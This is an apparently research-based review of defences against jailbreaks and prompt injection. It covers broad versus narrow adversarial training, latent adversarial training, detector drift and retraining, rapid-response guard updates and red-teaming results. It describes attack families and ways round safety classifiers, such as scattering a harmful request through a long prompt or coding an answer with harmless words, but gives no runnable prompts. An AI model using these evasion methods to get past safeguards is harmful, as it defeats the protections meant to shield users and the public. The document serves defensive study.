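Suppose there are three attack families, and the developer can train either narrowly on one of them, A, or broadly on all three. The success rates in the first three rows of this table are invented, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | Narrow training | Broad training |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 2% | 12% |
| Family B | 40% | 12% |
| Family C | 50% | 20% |
| Average if A makes up 90% of attacks | 6.3% | 12.4% |
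| Average if A makes up 60% of attacks | 19.2% | 13.6% |
| Average with equal weights | 30.7% | 14.7% |
| Worst family | 50% | 20% |

Let *p* be the probability that an attack comes from A, with B and C sharing the rest equally. Narrow training is better when

$$0.02\,p + 0.45\,(1-p) \;<\; 0.12\,p + 0.16\,(1-p)$$

which means when *p* is above 29/39, or about 74%. The threshold is this high because narrow training gains only 10 percentage points when A arrives and loses an average of 29 when something else does. A family can therefore be by far the most common and still not justify training on it alone.

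### When the attacker chooses

The calculation treats *p* as fixed, like the share of a flu strain. But an attacker who finds that A fails can try B or C. If every attacker uses whichever family works best, attacks succeed 50% of the time after narrow training and 20% after broad training, regardless of the forecast.

Real attackers are probably a mixture. Suppose a share *s* of attacks comes from people who pick whichever attack family works best, while the rest follow the forecast. If A makes up 90% of the forecast, broad training is better once *s* exceeds about 17%. Even if A makes up all of it, broad training is better once *s* exceeds 25%.

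Attackers can also try every family in turn, and broad training is much better against this. If success in one family is independent of success in another, at least one of three attempts succeeds 71% of the time after narrow training and 38% after broad training. If the same requests are vulnerable to all three families, the figures are 50% and 20%.

The forecast of which attacks to expect usually comes from attacks on an earlier model. If an attack was popular because it worked, training against it removes the reason people used it.

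### Protection against one threat can cost protection against another

The example assumes that broad training gives up some protection against A. If it didn't, the developer could always train broadly and ignore the forecast. In the Stable-GFlowNet experiment, however, training on the more varied attacks protected better against the original GFlowNet's attacks than training on those same attacks did. Image classifiers provide the clearest evidence that broad training can reduce protection against a particular attack.

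In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to one attack can conflict completely with robustness to another. Their artificial task has one strong feature, which usually indicates the right class, and many weak features that are reliable only together. One attack changes every feature slightly, which can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. The other changes a single feature a lot, which can reverse the strong feature but hardly affects the sum of the weak ones. A classifier is therefore vulnerable to one of the attacks whichever features it relies on. Averaged over the two attacks, no classifier can have a lower error rate than the 50% it would get by always guessing the same class.

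Results on real images are less extreme. The researchers trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against noise that changes every pixel slightly and noise that can change a few pixels a lot. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Training | Accuracy when the attacker picks the worse noise | Average over the two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Slight changes to every pixel only | 16.4% | 44.9% |
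| Large changes to a few pixels only | 53.1% | 60.0% |
| Both, equal weights | 59.4% | 62.5% |
| Both, worst case for each image | 61.1% | 64.1% |
| Best possible if the threats did not conflict | 66.2% | 68.6% |

The conflict reduced performance by about five percentage points, far less than leaving out one kind of noise did. The difference between equal weights and the worst case was under two points, and under one point when the second threat was rotating and shifting the image. Which attacks the developers included mattered more than how they weighted them.

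A model trained on two attacks separately can still be vulnerable to their combination. Tramèr and Boneh trained a model on both rotation and noise, but its accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% when they combined a small rotation with a small amount of noise. A list of jailbreak families has the same gap if it includes stories and translations but no translated stories.

Training against one kind of attack can even make a model more vulnerable to others. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues trained an image classifier against pixel noise and tested it on 18 other kinds of attack. Most versions saved during training did worse on those attacks than the original classifier.

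The most recent evidence shows that defending against strong versions of an attack can conflict with defending against weak versions of the same attack. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate classifiers at five strengths of pixel noise, including none. At nearly every strength, the classifier trained at that strength did best. On CIFAR-10, training on the strongest noise lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95% to 84%. Training on all five strengths equally gave 88% on unaltered images and 39% under the strongest noise, compared with 43% for the classifier trained only on the strongest noise.

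Their threat-conditional network, published in September 2026, reduces this conflict. It has one shared network and a small component that takes the attack strength ε as an input. If F(x) is what a layer computes from an image, the component changes it to

$$(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon))\odot F(x) + B(\varepsilon)$$

where Γ and B are learned adjustments and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The network can thus use different features for weak and strong attacks, with only 4.6% more parameters. Its average accuracy over the five strengths was 74.7%, compared with 71.2% for the ordinary classifier trained on all of them. This suggests that part of the conflict comes from forcing a model to respond in the same way to every threat.

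The method requires the attack strength as an input, which an attacker won't reveal. When Hou and Liu always set it to the maximum, the average was still 73.1%. But on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of images, a wide version of the network reached only 22% under the strongest noise, compared with 40% for the specialist. Jailbreak families also differ in kind, so a developer couldn't describe them with a single number for strength.

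### A bound on performance against unforeseen attacks

Dai and colleagues asked when protection against known attacks guarantees protection against unknown ones. They split a model into two parts. The feature extractor *h* turns an input into a list of numbers, and the classifier *g* uses those numbers to make a decision. Let S(x) be all the versions of input *x* that the training attacks can produce, and T(x) the larger set that later attacks can produce, which includes everything in S(x). The variation of the features under a set of attacks N is

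$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x_1,x_2 \in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert$$

For each input, this takes the two attacked versions whose features differ most, and then averages that difference over inputs. If R_S and R_T are the model's average losses under the worst attacks in S and T, then

$$R_T - R_S \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

The constant σ limits how much a difference in features can change the output of *g*, and ρ limits how much a change in output can change the loss. Both are Lipschitz constants.

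The worst attack in T and the worst attack in S both belong to T, so their features differ by no more than the variation under T. The classifier can magnify that difference by at most σ, and the loss can magnify the result by at most ρ. If ρ is 1, σ is 2 and the variation is 0.1, the later attacks can raise the average loss by at most 0.2.

The developer can't compute V(h,T) without knowing the later attacks. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function *s*, which limits how much the variation can grow:

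$$V(h,T) \le s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

The function must increase steadily with the variation under S and approach zero as that variation does. If such a function exists, a developer can reduce the bound by keeping features stable under the known attacks. The researchers tested this by adding a penalty for feature variation to adversarial training. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on one kind of noise, the penalty raised accuracy under an unfamiliar spatial distortion from 0.8% to 34.4%. But accuracy was only 11.8% when the attacker could choose among all the tested attacks, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

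The researchers proved that an expansion function exists for linear feature extractors and certain kinds of noise. They have no proof for neural networks, but they measured the variation in hundreds of saved versions of a standard image network and found that a straight line was enough to bound it. They warn that the bound may be too loose to predict the loss.

For an image, S can be every picture within a certain distance of the original, but for a language model, nobody has defined the set of all texts that make the same harmful request. A judge's verdict also jumps from failure to success, so it has no Lipschitz constant, and the bound would apply only to a smoother measure. Low variation isn't always desirable, because a model has to represent the difference between a request and a story to respond well to each.

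If a developer trains only on plain requests, S(x) contains just the request itself. The variation under S is then zero for every model, so it can't limit the variation under T. Yet in *AttentionSwitch*, training on plain requests protected models against several kinds of jailbreak. A model may therefore be well protected even when the theory doesn't guarantee it.

### Attacking the model's internal representation

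Listing attacks is difficult because people can disguise the same request in so many ways. Latent adversarial training tries to avoid the need for a list. As a model processes a text, each of its layers computes a hidden state, a set of numbers that represents the text so far. Different jailbreaks may change that state in similar ways. The developer can search for harmful changes to it directly, without finding a text that produces them.

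Let *h* now be the layers up to the chosen one and *g* the layers after it. For inputs x_i with correct responses y_i, Casper and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(g(h(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner step finds the most harmful change δ of size at most ε, and the outer step trains the model to respond correctly despite that change. Some of these changes don't correspond to any possible text, so the model also trains against attacks that nobody could carry out.

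Casper and colleagues first tested the idea on unfamiliar attacks against image classifiers, measuring the area under a curve of the best available trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. Latent training improved that area by 68% more than adversarial training on the images themselves did. For a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, tested on examples people had written to fool it, the advantage was only 1.1%. The researchers didn't test jailbreaks. They also found the method hard to configure, because its success depended on the choice of layer and it was unclear how large the changes should be.

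A closely related method, continuous adversarial training, trains a model on altered embeddings, the numbers that represent each piece of text when it enters the model. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studies why this should help against attacks made of real text. It proves that training on larger changes to the embeddings lowers an upper bound on the model's error under attacks on the original input. But the proof covers only simplified models, called linear transformers, that estimate a number from a series of examples. The result has not been proved for chatbots that must refuse harmful requests.

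### How well latent training works on held-out attacks

*MixAT* (2025) tested whether training on altered embeddings can replace training on a list of attacks, and then combined the two. Its method rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then searches for the most harmful small change to the rewrite's embeddings. Half of the training batches start from these rewrites and half from plain requests.

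The table shows results for Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The test used 40 harmful requests. "At least one" is the share of requests for which any attack worked, including simply asking. The last column is the share of safe requests that the model answered in XSTest, the over-refusal test.

| Trained against | Persuasion | PAIR | GCG strings | Human-written jailbreaks | At least one | Safe requests answered |
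|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| GCG strings | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Changed embeddings | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Persuasion | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Persuasion and changed embeddings, separately | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Changed embeddings of persuasive rewrites (MixAT) | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

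Training only on changed embeddings (latent training) protected well against GCG strings and human-written jailbreaks, even though the training included no examples of either. It protected much less well against persuasion and PAIR, which reword the whole request. Training on persuasion had nearly the opposite strengths. Combining the two methods gave broad protection, including against five attack families that weren't in the training set, so latent training worked best when added to training on a list of attacks.

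The GCG and MixAT rows are a real version of the worked example. GCG training is 12.5 percentage points better than MixAT against GCG strings but, on average, 27 points worse against the other five kinds of attack in the test. If those five were equally common, GCG strings would have to make up about 68% of all attacks for GCG training to be better overall.

The results on other models were mixed. MixAT's "at least one" rate was 7.5% on Qwen2.5-32B but 25% on Llama-3-8B, which is above the 20% ceiling in the paper's headline claim. One result also suggests that training against one family of attacks can make a model more vulnerable to another. On Qwen2.5-32B, training on persuasion alone raised AutoDAN's success rate from 17.5% to 55%, although it lowered the rate on the other three models.

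### What latent training costs

Changing embeddings is cheaper than searching for text attacks. *MixAT* estimates that training Zephyr-7B costs about $11 with its own method and $192 with GCG strings. When a tenth of MixAT's training examples were GCG attacks, its cost rose to about $80.

The loss of usefulness is more serious. *MixAT* reports that Llama-3-8B and the two larger Qwen models answered 98% to 99% of safe XSTest requests before training and only 40% to 47% afterwards, about the same as the CHASE defender. Some of the protection on these models may come from refusing too much. When Fu and Wang applied continuous adversarial training to Mistral-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 75% to 7%, but the share of the model's answers that a judge preferred to an older model's also fell, from 91% to 16%. A modified method raised this share to 29%, though on Llama-3.1-8B it reduced usefulness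 further.

Latent training can also require a lot of data. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) puts the requirement at more than 150,000 examples and proposes training on personality traits instead, which takes about a thousandth as many. Other recent work needed only a few thousand.

### Many internal attacks at once

Latent training can itself be too narrow if its search keeps finding the same kind of failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that most earlier methods push the model towards one fixed harmful answer, so it learns to resist little else. Their method, from October 2026, learns many changes together. It applies each one at an early layer and records the average shift c_k that it causes at a later layer across many harmful requests. It then looks for changes that maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix of shifts:

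$$\lVert [c_1,\dots,c_K] \rVert_*$$

The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it is large when the shifts are strong and differ from each other. Two shifts of length 1 give a norm of about 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. An attacker rewarded this way gets more reward for finding a second kind of failure, whereas the attackers described earlier kept repeating their best attack.

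The researchers compared the method with four other forms of latent training on seven types of attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average harmfulness score for translated requests fell from 0.16 to about 0.06 with the older methods and 0.04 with the new one. For requests disguised as programming tasks, the older methods lowered the score only from 0.23 to between 0.19 and 0.20, while the new one lowered it to 0.06. One of the older methods was DAT, in which Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model to generate a wider range of prompts and tried to fill gaps in the training distribution. DAT did no better than the other older methods on the programming attacks.

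Over-refusal still increased. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmless borderline requests rose from 10% to 20%, though the older methods raised it to between 27% and 38%. The comparison didn't include MixAT.

Chen and colleagues also trained one version on all 512 changes and another on the 64 that differed most, and found the two equally robust. They conclude that variety matters more than number. This is plausible, but they did not train a version on 64 similar changes, which would have isolated the effect of variety. They also acknowledge that latent methods, including theirs, explore only small changes to the hidden states that the training prompts produce.

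### Testing breadth by its outcome

The HIV mosaic vaccines scored well on coverage but didn't prevent infection in large trials. A more varied training set, or more varied changes to a hidden state, may likewise fail to make a model resist more kinds of attack, and the only way to find out is to attack the finished model.

Even results from attacks can mislead if the attacks are unsuitable. Tramèr and Boneh trained a classifier of handwritten digits against three kinds of noise, and it seemed to resist all of them. The test attacks used gradients, which indicate how to change an image to increase the model's error. The classifier had learned to ignore faint pixels, so the gradients often didn't indicate a useful change. Under attacks that didn't use gradients, its accuracy was only about 50%.

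A low training loss is not good evidence that a model is protected. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the version trained without internal attacks learned its refusals fastest and reached the lowest loss, but it was the easiest to jailbreak.

The choice of test attacks can also hide a weakness. In *MixAT*, after Llama-3-8B was trained on changed embeddings, none of the AutoDAN attacks and only 7.5% of the GCG attacks succeeded against it. A developer who tested only those two families would have missed the model's weakness to PAIR, which succeeded 70% of the time, about as often as before training. At least one of the tested attacks succeeded on 82.5% of the harmful requests. This rate is closer to what a persistent attacker would experience than an average over attack families.

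Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. With 40 requests, MixAT's 15% on Zephyr-7B means attacks succeeded on six of them, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%. The test is large enough to distinguish that rate from the 70% for changed embeddings alone, but not to show that adding GCG strings, which lowered the rate to 7.5%, helped. The benefit is probably real, though, because adding them also lowered the rate on two other models.

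## How fast do attacks change, and how often must training be renewed?

Even a broad training set is limited to what the developer knew when building it, so its protection can weaken as attackers find new methods. Developers can respond by retraining, which is much easier for a small guard classifier than for the main model. Retraining the classifier can take less than a day, while retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so the model's safety training may be months behind the latest jailbreaks.

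### How quickly a fixed detector goes out of date

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector once, on the first month of their data, and measured how its accuracy changed. They used about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The detector initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks. Nine months later it missed 5.5%, an average increase of about 0.6 percentage points a month.

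Nobody recorded how often people used each jailbreak in 2023, so the researchers simulated usage for most of the data. They used archived pages of JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreak templates and voted on them. Half of the simulated users chose a template with probability proportional to its net votes, and the other half with probability proportional to how fast its votes were rising. Suppose users choose between an old template that has 300 net votes and gains one a day, and a new one that has 100 and gains nine a day. The first group picks the new template 25% of the time and the second group picks it 90% of the time, so the new template makes up about 58% of attacks.

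The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, which means much of the measured change is public templates gaining and losing popularity. The data leaves out attacks spread over several turns, jailbreaks written for a single request, and attacks found by automated search. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. Attackers who test their prompts against a detector could make it out of date much faster.

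### Retraining a detector on its own labels

Retraining normally requires people to label new prompts, which is expensive. Piet and colleagues tried self-labelling instead. Each week, the current detector labelled that week's prompts, and the researchers trained a new detector on all the data so far, treating the labels as correct. They set the detectors to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts. Without retraining, the detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period. Weekly self-labelling reduced this to 0.3%, the same as retraining with correct labels for every prompt.

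Self-labelling, in which a detector trains on its own labels, works when attacks change in small steps. For example, suppose a detector recognises attacks up to two units away from its training examples, and attacks move one unit a week. Without retraining, it fails from the third week. With weekly retraining, new attacks are always one unit from examples it has just learned, so it labels them correctly. But if an attack appears five units away, the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that mistake.

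The detector also has to be accurate at the start. The researchers repeated the test with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a false alarm rate of 0.3%.

| Retraining | With correct labels | With the detector's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Every week | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Every month | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| Every two months | 0.4% | 4.5% |

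With so little starting data, self-labelling every two months was no better than never retraining. When the starting set was a full month of human-labelled data, monthly self-labelling did as well as weekly self-labelling in the last month of the test. So a good starting set can make up for a slower schedule, at least when attacks change this gradually.

When the researchers retrained the detector on only the half of the prompts it was least sure about, it missed 2.2% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 1%, slightly more than the 2.0% it missed without retraining. A detector is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is unsure about, so this selection probably raised the share of wrong labels in the training data.

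Self-labelling may also work less well on real traffic, where jailbreaks are rarer. They make up about one in six prompts in this dataset. If they made up one in a thousand, a detector with a miss rate of 0.3% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about as many harmless prompts as jailbreaks. Training on those harmless prompts as attacks could increase over-refusal.

### Finding attacks the detector has never seen

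Piet and colleagues tested the detector on a sudden change by using attacks from GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods absent from their dataset. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, the self-labelling detector caught 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN.

The researchers therefore built a separate monitor that identifies jailbreaks by what they do. First, the monitor checks whether the main model's answer was harmful, and ignores the prompt if it wasn't. A language model then separates the jailbreak from the harmful request inside it. Finally, the monitor combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each about a different type of harm, and sends them to a small test model. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

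The monitor counts types of harm because some prompts produce a harmful answer without being reusable jailbreaks. For example, a long story about one harmful topic may lead the model to write about that topic whichever request is substituted into the prompt. All ten answers would then be harmful but contain only one type of harm.

The monitor caught 79% of the GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN attacks that had produced harmful answers. On the ordinary dataset, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 1%, a worse result than the retrained detector's. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could add what it finds to the detector's training set. It can't prevent the first harmful answer, because its analysis starts from that answer. It would also miss an attack whose answers look harmless to the first check.

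### Turning one example into a thousand

A developer may have only one example of a new attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to use so little data to block a whole class of attacks. A language model summarises how the observed jailbreak works and writes variants of it that pursue other harmful goals. The developer fine-tunes the guard on these variants and on harmless prompts.

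The researchers tested this with six attack strategies and three main models, all guarded by Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta. They generated up to 1,000 variants per strategy, then measured how often new attacks of the same kind succeeded, and how often altered versions did, such as those with a different cipher or an additional disguise. Fine-tuning the guard with one observed example per strategy cut the success rate more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for altered versions. If an attack had worked half the time, it would then work about 0.2% of the time, and its altered versions about 3%.

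Most of the benefit came from the variants. Without them, the average attack success rate over both tests was 12%, and with 1,000 per strategy it was about 1.3%. The researchers repeated examples when they had fewer variants to keep the training set the same size, so the improvement came from more varied examples rather than a larger number of them. Replacing the weakest variant-writing model with the strongest lowered the success rate by about another 40%, though results didn't improve steadily across the models in between.

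Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules to block the attacks. The rules reduced the attacks' success more than 15-fold but did much worse than the fine-tuned guard on altered versions. Rules can be useful while a developer retrains the guard, but attackers can get round them more easily.

The refusal rate on ordinary requests rose only slightly after fine-tuning. However, the researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, so none came from an attacker studying the retrained guard. They acknowledge that attackers who understand the method might design attacks to exploit it. The method also assumes that the developer notices the first successful attack.

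### Rapid response in production

Several later systems automate more of this process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) flags unfamiliar prompts and updates the guard to handle them. *DARWIN* (2026) continuously trains a guard against an attacker that also keeps changing, and the guard recognised an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine tests. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for new public jailbreak datasets on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly. It chooses datasets partly by popularity, so it may miss rare attacks.

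The clearest figures on speed come from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a small commercial guard that the Chinese company Sangfor has been updating this way since April 2026. Staff first confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write roughly 4,000 training examples in five hours. Half are harmless, many of them close to the boundary. Checking the data takes three hours and training takes six, so an update takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the guard needs a second stage of training. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours per threat.

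In two months, 15 threats needed an update, and the system handled 14 of them without further help. Staff had previously managed three or four a month, so at the new rate their backlog would have grown by about four a month. The system failed on one attack, which was in a language with little training data. The models that write the examples also handled that language poorly.

The new data corrected different kinds of error. The table compares the original guard with the updated guard on two of the threats.

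| Threat | Harmful requests caught, before and after | Harmless requests flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 43% → 99% | 18% → 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 97% → 98% | 67% → 1.7% |

The original guard already caught nearly all the role-play attacks, but only by blocking most harmless role-play too. For this threat, the update helped mainly by reducing over-refusal.

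Updates against some threats gave limited protection against others. Ming and colleagues measured the guard's F1 score, which is 100 if the guard makes no errors and falls when it misses attacks or raises false alarms. The original guard scored 58 on requests disguised in mathematical notation. Five updates against other threats raised the score to 69, and an update against this disguise raised it to 97.

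The system's main weakness is noticing new threats. To find harmful topics missing from the training data, it converts each conversation into an embedding φ(x) and calculates its average distance from the ten most similar training examples:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x' \in \text{nearest }10}\big(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\big)$$

A conversation counts as unusual if its score exceeds that of 99% of the training examples. Staff review unusual conversations only once there are at least 30 similar ones, so this check would miss a harmful topic that comes up ten times. Sangfor relies on people to spot new jailbreak techniques by following customer reports, internal red teaming, research papers and security forums.

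Automatic triggers can also miss harmful content. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard, two kinds of misinformation never triggered it because the text looked ordinary. The 16 to 24 hours start when staff confirm a threat, and an attack may have been working for weeks by then.

### When new data is not enough

Some attacks succeed because a safety classifier lacks information it needs. Additional red teaming of the original Constitutional Classifiers, which checked prompts and answers separately, revealed two such weaknesses. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a long, mostly harmless prompt. Others got the model to answer with harmless words in place of sensitive ones, so the answer made sense only to someone who had read the prompt.

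More examples can't fully solve the second problem, because a classifier needs to see the prompt to tell identical answers apart. If the same text appears as a real recipe in 999 conversations and as a coded harmful answer in one, a classifier that sees only the answer must either block all the recipes or let the harmful answer through.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore replaced the prompt classifier with one that checks the prompt, then checks the answer in the context of that prompt as the model writes it. They used their standard prompt classifier for this without special training, so the improvement came from the design rather than new training data. But some of the gain may be due to size, because this classifier was larger than the one that had previously checked answers.

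The table shows the results of red teaming on this system and three others. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100% |
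| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5% |

The final system needs little extra compute because its first check reuses numbers the main model has already computed. Only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to a separate classifier.

The counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and payments changed partway through.

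Four attacks got the first system to answer all eight questions, and red teamers took an average of 27 hours to find each one. One attack got the second system to do so, after 100 hours. Participants in the bounty programme found no such attack on the third system, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty can therefore miss attacks that better-equipped people can find.

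The disguises also make the model less useful to attackers. Two attacks that broke up requests and obscured the answers lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues worry about this gap because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that do less damage to the answers.

### How an update can erase earlier protection

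Updating a model only on the newest attack can weaken its protection against older ones, because nothing in the training objective preserves that protection. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues measured this loss in image classifiers in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025). They trained a classifier on images with small pixel changes, then updated it on images with spatial distortions. Its accuracy under the pixel attack fell from 69.7% to 45.5%.

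To limit the loss, the researchers added a penalty to the training objective, a technique called regularisation. If z(x) is the list of scores the classifier gives the possible classes for image *x*, and C(x) is the set of attacked versions of that image, the new objective is

$$\text{loss under attack} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\lVert z(x')-z(x_i)\rVert$$

The penalty measures how far an attack can move the scores, and λ sets its weight. Dai and colleagues proved that the difference in average loss between two attacks is limited by how far both can move the scores, plus a term for sampling error. Keeping the scores stable under one attack can therefore help against the other. Unlike the previous section's bound for unforeseen attacks, this bound doesn't require the new attacks to include the old ones.

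With the penalty in both the original training and the update, accuracy under the first attack fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%. The researchers then added two more attacks, one at a time. The table compares several ways of updating the classifier. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy when the attacker can pick the most damaging of the four attacks for each image.

| Training data for each update | First attack, after the first update | Worst of four attacks, after all updates |
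|---|---|---|
| New attack only | 45.5% | 2.5% |
| New attack only, with the penalty | 62.2% | 19.2% |
| Old and new attacks | 57.9% | 29.4% |
| Old and new attacks, with the penalty | 59.2% | 34.9% |
| Worst known attack for each image | 57.1% | 36.0% |

The penalty helped most after a single update. Over several updates, keeping old attacks in the training data mattered more. Training a new classifier from scratch on the worst of the four attacks reached 37.4%, slightly better than any series of updates. But it took 61 hours, compared with 27 for the updates that used old and new attacks with the penalty. Training from scratch also protected better on two other sets of images.

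These classifiers are much simpler than language models, but Sangfor takes a similar precaution. For each update, it retrains the guard from its base model on the data it has kept from every threat so far. After five more updates, the score on the first threat had fallen only from 96.7 to 96.2. To limit the growth of the training set, Sangfor keeps only 50% to 70% of each batch. It keeps every example that the current guard classifies incorrectly or with low confidence, and some of the easy ones. Training on the hard examples alone lowered scores on two threats by eight or nine points.

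### Training an attacker and a defender in turns

A developer can also look for new attacks before users find them. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) had a language model extract attack strategies from ten research papers. An attacker model then tried these strategies, analysed its failures and proposed new strategies. After each round, the researchers trained the defender model to refuse the successful attacks, starting from the original defender each time to limit forgetting.

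Each test used 100 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any of eight attacks worked.

| Stage | Requests broken |
|---|---|
| Original defender, untrained attacker | 55% |
| Original defender, after training the attacker | 73% |
| First updated defender, same attacker | 4% |
| First updated defender, after more attacker training | 9% |
| Second updated defender, same attacker | 7% |

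The researchers measured the falls to 4% and 7% before the attacker had trained against the updated defender. After the attacker trained against the first updated defender, its success against that defender more than doubled. The researchers didn't repeat this step for the second. The attacker's methods also changed, with fiction and role-play falling from about a quarter of the successful strategies in the first round to less than 5% in the second, while technical and indirect wording became more common.

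Protection carried over unevenly to attacks that the researchers had left out of the process. By the looser of two ways of counting successes, one of these attacks succeeded 100% of the time against the original defender, 96% after the first round and 38% after the second. By the stricter count, the original defender already resisted most attempts. Two rounds are too few to show whether protection continues to improve over a model's lifetime.

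The defender's average score on general abilities stayed at about 56%, though accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75% to 68%. The researchers used prompts from XSTest, the usual test of over-refusal, as training data, so a good score on that test would have been weak evidence that the defender still answered harmless requests.

### What developers disclose about their update cycles

OpenAI and Google have described continuous updates against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads, such as an email. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the process for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train an AI attacker, which can try each attack in a simulation before committing to it. The attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read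 the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from users. When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against that class.

In December 2025, OpenAI released an updated agent to all Atlas users after its attacker discovered a new class of attacks. OpenAI doesn't say how long the update took or how much it lowered the attack success rate, so outsiders can't tell how well the process works.

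Google also tests its models continuously. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes running adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains how Google updates the defences around Gemini in products such as Gmail. Staff reproduce each new attack and add it to a catalogue, and a program generates variants of it, much as in Rapid Response.

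Google then updates some defences faster than others. It can change simple rules, such as which web addresses the system removes, without retraining. Retraining classifiers takes longer. Google also revises the instructions for its language-model defences and trains Gemini itself on the new attacks. Gavish doesn't say how long any of these steps takes. Google tests the classifiers on variants kept out of training, but these come from the same generator as the training variants, so the results may be weak evidence of how the classifiers would handle new families of attacks.

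### When fast response can replace forecasting

Updating a guard is much faster than updating a flu vaccine. The first doses of a vaccine are ready 22 to 26 weeks after WHO announces the strains, while Sangfor's slower guard updates take 24 hours. The CDC identified subclade K in June 2025, too late to change that winter's vaccine. If a guard's developer had identified a new attack in June, the update could have been ready the same week.

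A developer who can update this quickly has less need to predict which attacks will be common next year. Peng and colleagues argue that rapid response is enough only if the developer also notices new attacks quickly and each failure does little harm. As a rough estimate, the harm before an update takes effect is

$$H = c\,r\,(D+U)$$

where *r* is the number of successful attacks a day, *c* is the average harm from each, *D* is the number of days before the developer notices, and *U* is the number of days the update takes. Suppose a new jailbreak succeeds 20 times a day, and the developer takes ten days to notice it and one day to update the guard. It will succeed 220 times. Cutting the update to one hour would prevent only about 19 of these successes, but noticing after two days would prevent 160. Once updates take a day, faster detection is usually worth more than faster training.

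Detection depends on who finds the attack. Bounty programmes and monitoring work best if most people who discover jailbreaks are well-intentioned and use methods similar to those of malicious users. Someone who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it rarely may never trigger a monitor that requires 30 similar conversations.

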